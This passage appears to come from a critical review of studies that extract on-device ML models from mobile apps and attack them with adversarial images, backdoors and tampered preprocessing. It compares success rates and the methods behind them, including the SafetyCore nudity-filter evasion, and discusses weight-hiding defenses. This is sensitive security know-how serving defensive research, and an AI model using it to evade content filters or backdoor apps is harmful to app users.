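They tried it on ten Core ML models with ten attack algorithms. For comparison, they ran the 2021 base-model attack, which couldn't attack two of the models because TensorFlow Hub had no model similar enough. The table gives the average share of altered pictures that fooled each model.

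| App | Task | Base-model attack | Own weights, Android model | Own weights, iOS model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP Smart | document types | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| PayPal | image classification | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Merlin Bird ID | birds | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Seek | plants and animals | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Smart Bird ID | birds | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sticker Maker Studio | dividing a picture into regions | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
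| Scentbird | finding a box | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Scentbird | finding a box, second model | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gradient | gender | – | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hoop | nudity | – | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The adversarial images made from the Android models were almost as effective on the iOS models, so Core ML's protection of the weights made hardly any difference. Using the model's own weights roughly doubled the success rate on the eight models that both methods could attack. Hu and colleagues give the average success rate for the iOS models as 75% in the introduction, but the table supports 70%.

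Merlin's model files are called "geo_v17" on Android and "geo_v18" on iOS, so the two apps seem to have contained different versions of the model. The attack still fooled the iOS model with 76% of the pictures. A small update therefore may not stop an attacker who has the previous version.

The researchers used ten pictures for each pairing of model and algorithm. They first checked that the app recognised the pictures correctly, and three doctoral students then rejected alterations that people could easily notice. Three of the ten models outline or locate objects, and the paper doesn't define what counts as a wrong answer for them.

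The results don't show that gradients made the attacks succeed. The pointwise and boundary attacks need only a model's outputs, and they fooled the Android models 72% and 70% of the time, about as often as the gradient-based algorithms. An attacker could have run these two on the original Android file without rebuilding anything. The best algorithm, at 85%, was Clipping-Aware Noise, which may not use gradients either and had the largest budget. All ten algorithms ran on a copy of the exact model, and that seems to have mattered more than the gradients.

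The leak can also go the other way. Hu and colleagues examined 226 models from 62 pairs of apps more closely and found 24 that the developer had encrypted or obfuscated on Android. They advise developers to protect a model equally on both systems, since an attacker needs only the less protected copy.

### Changing the app and leaving the picture alone

In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) changed the code that prepares a picture for the model, for example so that it rotated the picture or resized it badly. The model then gave a poor answer, although its weights and the original picture were unchanged.

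This attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning, but he has to get a tampered app onto the victim's phone. The researchers assume that he unpacks the app, inserts his code, repackages it and offers it in an app store that does little checking. In the other studies, the victim uses the genuine app, and the attacker has to get an altered picture in front of it. Someone whose code already runs inside the victim's app could also replace the model's answer, so the study shows more about tampered apps than about weaknesses of image models.

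Sang and colleagues found TFLite in 517 of 1,046 apps from Google Play, and 320 of the 517 used ML Kit, Google's ready-made toolkit. They report successful attacks on 261 of the 320 (81.56%), a figure that counts the apps into which they managed to insert their code. They show the effect in only two apps, in which face detection and selfie background removal stopped working after they changed the rotation. They also enlarged the pictures in Google's sample face-detection code, which slowed detection.

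### Google's picture filter in 2025

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025), by researchers at the company Skyld AI, used REOM on SafetyCore, a system service that Google distributes to Android phones. Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024. It runs on the phone and detects nudity and other sensitive content in pictures. Google Messages blurs the pictures that SafetyCore flags and shows a warning. The researchers found SafetyCore's TFLite model unencrypted among the service's files.

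They rebuilt the model with REOM and found no significant difference between its outputs and the original's. They then altered three harmless pictures with PGD and sent them to a phone through Google Messages, which blurred all three. They don't report how many pictures they tried, so the result doesn't give a success rate.

Zhou and colleagues left open whether the change to a picture would survive saving and sending. In this test, the researchers saved the altered pictures as ordinary image files, and the change survived both. They used a lossless format because JPEG would have removed part of the change, so a messaging service that recompresses pictures might weaken the attack.

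The published example makes the filter flag a harmless picture as explicit, which is less useful to an attacker than the reverse. The same was true of the attack on a nudity filter by Deng and colleagues in 2022. Guyomard and colleagues write that their method can also get an explicit picture past the filter, but they left out an example for ethical reasons. This is plausible, because Zhou and colleagues had high success rates when they chose the wrong answer in advance. But three blurred pictures don't support the further claim that attackers can fully bypass the filter with any picture.

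All phones with the same version of SafetyCore share one model, so a picture that fools one should fool the rest. The researchers note that a new version of the model may stop such pictures from working, though an attacker could extract the new model and start again.

In another 2025 test, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and analysed them to identify targets. It planted backdoors by altering the target models so that a hidden pattern in a picture triggers a wrong answer. On average, the attack succeeded 12.50% more often than an earlier backdoor method, but the attacker has to get the altered model onto the victim's phone.

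### Hiding the weights

Developers can try to hide the weights from attackers. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) renames a model's operations, moves its weights out of the model file and adds misleading layers. The developer ships the model with a modified version of the TFLite software that can still run it. This should stop a converter like REOM, which relies on recognising operations. The same group later showed that an attacker could still recover the model by watching the app while it ran. Their response, *DynaMO* (2024), scrambles the weights of paired operations so that the result is correct only when both run.

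In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues collected the measured effects and costs of these and other protections.

| Protection | Method | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ModelObfuscator* | disguised structure and weights | structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | about 20% more memory, 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger app |
| *DynaMO* | scrambled, paired operations | weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
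| MMGuard | weights usable only with a key tied to the app | a copied model is useless without the key | 50 to 69% longer start-up; worked on 37 of 43 apps |
| NNSplitter | 0.002% of the weights kept in secure hardware | accuracy without them falls to 10% | secure hardware needed |

These figures measure how well a protection prevents theft, not how often altered pictures still fool a protected model. A thief needs a model that works well, but an attacker who wants to fool the app needs only one similar enough to the app's model for altered pictures to transfer. An attacker who recovers half of the weights might fill in the rest by training on the app's answers, but nobody seems to have published a test of how well that works.

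Another method is to compile the model into program code, so that the app contains no model file. Researchers have since built tools for recovering models from such code. *NeuroDeX* describes one, and *NeuroScope*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, describes another and lists grey-box and white-box attacks among its uses.

The strongest protection runs the model in secure hardware, a part of the phone's processor that even someone with full control of the operating system can't read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) keeps a language model's weights there, and the first word of an answer takes 5.2 to 28.3% longer to appear, according to Huang and colleagues. Secure memory is scarce, so other designs keep only part of the model there and send scrambled weights to the faster ordinary processors.

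A public base model can help an attacker undo that scrambling. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack that recovers a language model's private weights by matching its scrambled weights against those of the public model it was built from. They also propose a stronger scrambling method to stop the attack.

Even if the weights were perfectly hidden, the attacker could still run the app on his own phone and see its answers. He could then train a student model, as Cao and colleagues did, or find the public base model if he can guess it. Hiding the weights therefore limits him to attacking through surrogates. Judging roughly from Zhou and colleagues' comparison, this would have cut his success from 99% to 17% at a distance of 1, and by less at larger distances.

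### Apps built on public language models

Phones can now run language models too, including public ones such as the smaller versions of Google's Gemma 4. An app that used one unchanged would have weights that anyone can download, so an attacker could compute gradients without unpacking the app. Attacks on text are harder because words can't change by a tiny amount, as Guyomard and colleagues point out. But vision-language models also accept images, so image attacks should in principle work on them.

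A brief literature search found no demonstrated attack of this kind on an Android app built on a public language or vision-language model, but the search was too narrow to rule one out, particularly for vision-language models. Huang and colleagues write in the 2026 survey that security assessment beyond computer vision "remains unexplored", which also suggests a gap.

Researchers have found a simpler weakness in Android apps that use language models. *LM-Scout* (2025) reports that 127 of 181 such apps didn't properly stop outsiders from using the model behind the app. In many cases, the researchers could automatically create a script that gave an attacker unrestricted access at the developer's expense. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model, and the weakness would exist whether or not the model was public.

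## Which kinds of app were most exposed, and how far the figures compare

The headline results of these studies range from 17% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from what each study counted and from whether the attacker had the model's own weights. The results also don't support a firm ranking of app types, because skin-disease apps were the easiest to fool in two studies, while a surrogate attack in a third almost never fooled a skin-cancer model.

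### Six studies side by side

The table covers the studies that published success rates for altered pictures on models taken from apps.

| Study | Model used to make the pictures | Tested | Pictures per test | Largest change allowed | What counted as success | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | public base model | 10 apps | 10 | different for each algorithm | for an app, one misjudged picture | 100% of apps, 23% of pictures |
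| Cao and colleagues, 2021 | VGG trained on the app's answers | the same 10 apps | a fifth of each collection (2,657 counted for the fruit app) | 12/255 per pixel value | the app misjudges a picture it had got right | 66.60% of pictures |
| Huang and Chen, 2022 | two-class copy retrained from the base model | 53 apps | 50 in the three published cases | not stated | altered pictures fool the app unnoticed, with no minimum number | 71.7% of apps |
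| Deng and colleagues, 2022 | the model itself or a substitute | 245 models | 50 per class | 16/255 per pixel value | one algorithm fools the model with 80% of the pictures | 47.35% of models |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Android copy of an iOS model | 10 models | 10 per algorithm | different for each algorithm | the model misjudges a picture it had got right | 70% of pictures |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | the model itself, rebuilt | 9 models | 848 or 10,000 | total distance of 1 | the model misjudges a picture it had got right | 99% of pictures, 17% through a surrogate |

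### What the percentages count

The 100%, 71.7% and 47.35% are model success rates, while the 66.60% and 23% are sample success rates. Converting between the two requires the results for each app. Of the four studies behind these figures, only the one by Huang and colleagues includes those results in full.

In their table, the same altered pictures defeat all ten apps if one misjudged picture is enough, six if an app must misjudge half of an algorithm's pictures, and only one under the 80% rule that Deng and colleagues used.

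Cao and colleagues give the lowest rate, the highest rate and the average in their text, which is enough to limit how many of the ten apps would count as defeated under the 80% rule. The highest rate was 91.10%, so at least one app would count. The lowest was 34.98%, so the other eight apps must average 67.49% for the overall average to be 66.60%. If six of those eight had reached 80%, the remaining two would have to average less than 30%, which is below the study's minimum. At most six of the ten apps would therefore count as defeated, and the 66.60% average could correspond to a model success rate anywhere between 10% and 60%.

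The denominators differ too. Huang and Chen's 71.7% is a share of the apps whose model resembled a public one, which leaves out the apps their method wasn't designed for. Deng and colleagues' 47.35% is a share of every distinct model they found, including audio and text models they never attacked. These choices raise the first rate and lower the second, so the gap isn't evidence that the two-class copy is the better attack.

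Even the two sample success rates come from different calculations as well as different attacks. The 23% averages results from eleven algorithms and probably includes pictures that the apps misjudged before the attack, while the 66.60% does neither.

### Rates by task

The next table sorts the published rates by task. A dash means that none of the six studies published a rate.

| Task | Pictures made on a surrogate | Pictures made on the model's own weights |
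|---|---|---|
| Skin disease | 57% (Huang and colleagues), 94% (Huang and Chen), 3% (Zhou and colleagues) | 100% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Traffic lights | 8 of 10 (Deng and colleagues) | – |
| Traffic signs | 76% (Huang and Chen) | – |
| Banknotes | 56% (Huang and Chen) | – |
| Plants | 27% (Huang and colleagues), 41% (Zhou and colleagues) | 99.9% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Flowers | 10% (Huang and colleagues) | – |
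| Products | 12% (Huang and colleagues) | – |
| Faces | actors 8% (Huang and colleagues) | gender 82% (Hu and colleagues) |
| Road conditions | 7% (Huang and colleagues) | – |
| Content filters | – | nudity 76% (Hu and colleagues) |

The rates in the surrogate column come from different attacks, so they don't reliably rank the kinds of app by exposure. Skin, traffic and money apps are at the top, but most of the rates there come from newer attacks that trained a surrogate for the particular app. Faces and road conditions are at the bottom, where all of the rates come from the 2021 base-model attack. For banknotes, the only base-model rate is the roughly 23% implied by Huang and Chen's comparison, which is probably the 2021 average over ten other apps. Nobody published a rate for the two-class copy on products or actors.

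Four tasks appear in both the 2021 study and the surrogate test by Zhou and colleagues. In 2021 the order was skin cancer (57%), plants (27%), ImageNet categories (26%) and fruit (4%). In the later test it was plants (41%), ImageNet categories (10%), fruit (4%) and skin cancer (3%). Some of the models may differ between the two, since Zhou and colleagues took part of their set from TensorFlow Hub.

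The fruit model is almost certainly the same one. Its rate was 4% with the base-model attack and 99.55% with the attack that used its own weights. This difference between methods is larger than the difference between the most and least exposed apps in the 2021 study.

The same attack can succeed at similar rates on models built for different tasks. Hu and colleagues ran the base-model attack on eight iOS models that sort documents, name birds, cut out backgrounds or find a box, and its success rates were all between 28% and 39%.

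The only published rate for content filters doesn't separate nude pictures that passed from harmless pictures that the filter flagged. The test on the filter in 19 apps used one harmless picture, the test on Google's SafetyCore used three, and neither produced a rate.

### Road conditions and traffic lights

The results for the two road models seem to contradict each other. The base-model attack fooled the road-condition model in Tencent Map with 7% of the altered pictures, while Deng and colleagues fooled the traffic-light model in the Nexar dash-cam app in eight of ten tries.

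One model apparently detects potholes and the other coloured lights. The attack on Nexar also took more work, because the attackers trained a substitute on the answers to 50,000 queries, while the 2021 attackers used a public MobileNet unchanged.

Another study of Tencent Map suggests that the method explains much of the gap. Cao and colleagues trained a surrogate model on the app's answers to a public collection of road pictures. Their lowest success rate across ten apps was 34.98%, so their attack fooled Tencent Map's road-condition model with at least that share of the pictures, about five times the 2021 average.

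The 7% is also an average over eleven algorithms, six of which never fooled the model. The best one fooled it with three of ten pictures. If two models were equally easy to fool, a gap as large as three versus eight out of ten would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that traffic-light models are more exposed than road-condition models.

### Why some models were easier to fool

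**Closeness to the base model.** When the attacker uses the public model as the surrogate, the app model's similarity to it predicts the attack's success well, with a correlation of 0.93 in the 2021 study. Similarity predicts much less when the attacker retrains the surrogate. Attacks built with the two-class copies that Huang and Chen trained did no worse against models with 60 retrained layers than against models with none, and they succeeded most often against the real app whose model differed from the public one in every layer.

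A model with no close public match isn't necessarily robust either. Hu and colleagues tested two such models, a gender classifier and a nudity filter, neither of which had a close match on TensorFlow Hub. Adversarial images made using the models' own weights fooled their Android versions 79% of the time on average, compared with 71% for the other eight models. Training a model from scratch may therefore block attacks through a public base model without making the model harder to fool.

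**Number and similarity of classes.** Deng and colleagues linked exposure to having more than ten classes, but that link doesn't hold everywhere. The skin-cancer app that Huang and Chen fooled 94% of the time showed scores for only four answers, and Nexar's model also has four. In Huang and Chen's laboratory tests, the enhanced copy's success rate was 24% with 10 classes, 78% with 43 and 48% with 102. The model with 43 classes reads traffic signs, many of which look alike, so the similarity of the classes fits these three results better than their number does.

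The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that classes affect how small a change is enough to fool a model. At their smallest budget, the nine models fell into two groups:

- ImageNet categories, plants, cassava disease, birds and insects, with success rates from 42% to 89%
- fruit, skin cancer, sign language and plant disease, all below 3%

Most models in the first group distinguish many species or objects, although the cassava model probably has only a few classes. At the largest budget, the difference between the groups disappeared, and the attack fooled each of the nine models with at least 96% of the pictures. Differences in budget may also explain why skin cancer ranked differently between studies. A skin-cancer model that needs a larger change to be fooled would look robust in a test with a small budget and exposed in one with a large budget.

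Accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't explain the two groups. The two least accurate models were the ImageNet model at 71% and the skin-cancer model at 81%. At the smallest budget, the attack fooled the ImageNet model on 89% of the pictures and the skin-cancer model on 2%.

Deng and colleagues compared 20 models with their quantized versions and found the quantized ones 5 to 10 points harder to fool. The 2021 results show no such advantage. Three of the ten model files, those of Taobao, Image Checker and Bei Ke, have names that indicate quantization. The base-model attack fooled these three with 22% of the pictures on average and the other seven with 23%. This is only a rough check, because some of the seven may also be quantized.

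In the bulk test of 245 models, the effect of quantization is hard to separate from that of file format. Of the 238 quantized copies that the researchers could load, 200 were TFLite models, for which they had no gradients. An attack on one of these may have failed because of the quantization or because of the missing gradients.

A missing label file can keep an attacker from setting up an attack, as in some of Huang and Chen's 15 failures, but it doesn't change how the model responds to an altered picture. Deng and colleagues found label files for about half of their 960 copies but don't report whether attacks succeeded more often on those models, so an effect is plausible but unmeasured.

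### What ten pictures can show

A success rate from a small test can be far from the true rate, which is the share of all suitable pictures that would fool the model. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. If researchers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain it. The intervals here use Wilson's formula, which works better for small tests than the simplest textbook one:

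(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of tries and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Nexar, p is 0.8 and n is 10, so the interval is centered at 0.717 and extends 0.227 in each direction. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nexar, traffic lights | 8 of 10 pictures | 49% to 94% |
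| Tencent Map, best algorithm | 3 of 10 pictures | 11% to 60% |
| Any zero in the 2021 table | 0 of 10 pictures | 0% to 28% |
| Skin-cancer app in 2021, best algorithm | 9 of 10 pictures | 60% to 98% |
| Banknote app | 28 of 50 pictures | 42% to 69% |
| Fruit app, most successful setting of the trained surrogate | 1,899 of 2,657 pictures | 70% to 73% |
| Apps defeated by the two-class copy | 38 of 53 apps | 58% to 82% |
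| Models defeated in the bulk test | 116 of 245 models | 41% to 54% |

The ranges for the skin-cancer and road-condition apps in the 2021 study barely overlap, so the difference is probably real. Most apps in the middle of that study's ranking could swap places if the test were repeated with ten new pictures. A study would need about 100 pictures per app to reliably distinguish an app that the attack fools 60% of the time from one that it fools 40% of the time. Only Cao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues clearly tested on that scale, and the former don't give the individual rates in their text.

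The intervals also assume that the pictures are a random sample of what users would photograph. The 2021 researchers picked theirs by hand from the internet, and a clear, well-lit picture of a plant from a search engine may be easier or harder to alter successfully than a user's blurry photograph. The formula can't account for this difference. The 2,657 pictures give a precise rate for the fruit app, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about the plant app or any other.

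### How the studies chose their apps

None of the studies sampled apps or models at random, so their intervals for apps and models don't describe Android apps in general.

The 2021 study by Huang and colleagues and the 2022 study by Huang and Chen kept only apps whose model was at least 80% similar in structure to one on TensorFlow Hub. All ten apps in the 2021 study used MobileNet, as did 24 of the 56 models in the 2022 study. Attacks through a public model should work best on these apps, so the reported success rates are probably higher than they would be for on-device models in general. Both studies also found models by looking for the usual TFLite file names, which misses many encrypted or renamed models.

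Zhou and colleagues chose their nine models partly because large public collections of suitable pictures existed for them. Such collections also make it easy for an attacker to train a surrogate, and the developer may have trained the app's model on the same pictures. The test did not include models that recognise something rare or private.

Most of the detailed results are for image classifiers, but these may be a small part of what phones run. Hu and colleagues examined 420 models in 68 iOS apps and found 46 image classifiers (11%), compared with 68 photo-beautifying models, 39 face detectors and 36 models that read text. Deng and colleagues classed 465 of their 960 copies (48%) as image classifiers, perhaps because they used broader categories. By either count, many on-device models do something other than classify images, and altered pictures could affect them in ways that a rate of wrong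 labels doesn't measure.

Deng and colleagues collected few models from finance and medical apps, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Of their 960 copies, 587 (61%) came from photo, entertainment and beauty apps, 55 from finance apps and 16 from medical apps. The finance models mainly recognise faces, and no success rate has been published for that group. Developers of finance and medical apps also have more reason to encrypt a model or restrict its use with a licence, so the models that researchers could reach may not be typical of the field.

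The six studies overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Cao and colleagues reused the ten apps from 2021, and Zhou and colleagues took some of their models from the same set. Yujin Huang is an author of three of the six papers, and Mingyi Zhou worked at the same university. Only Deng and colleagues were a separate research group that collected its own apps, and they published the fewest results for individual models.

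The six studies give separate success rates for 43 models from apps and public collections, counting each model once per study. At most 33 of these are different models, because the same ten apps appear in both 2021 studies. They cover every task in the table above, from skin disease to nudity, and several tasks have only one model. Cao and colleagues, who had the largest test sets of the 2021 and 2022 studies with rates for individual apps, write that they don't attempt to generalise their results to all deep learning apps.
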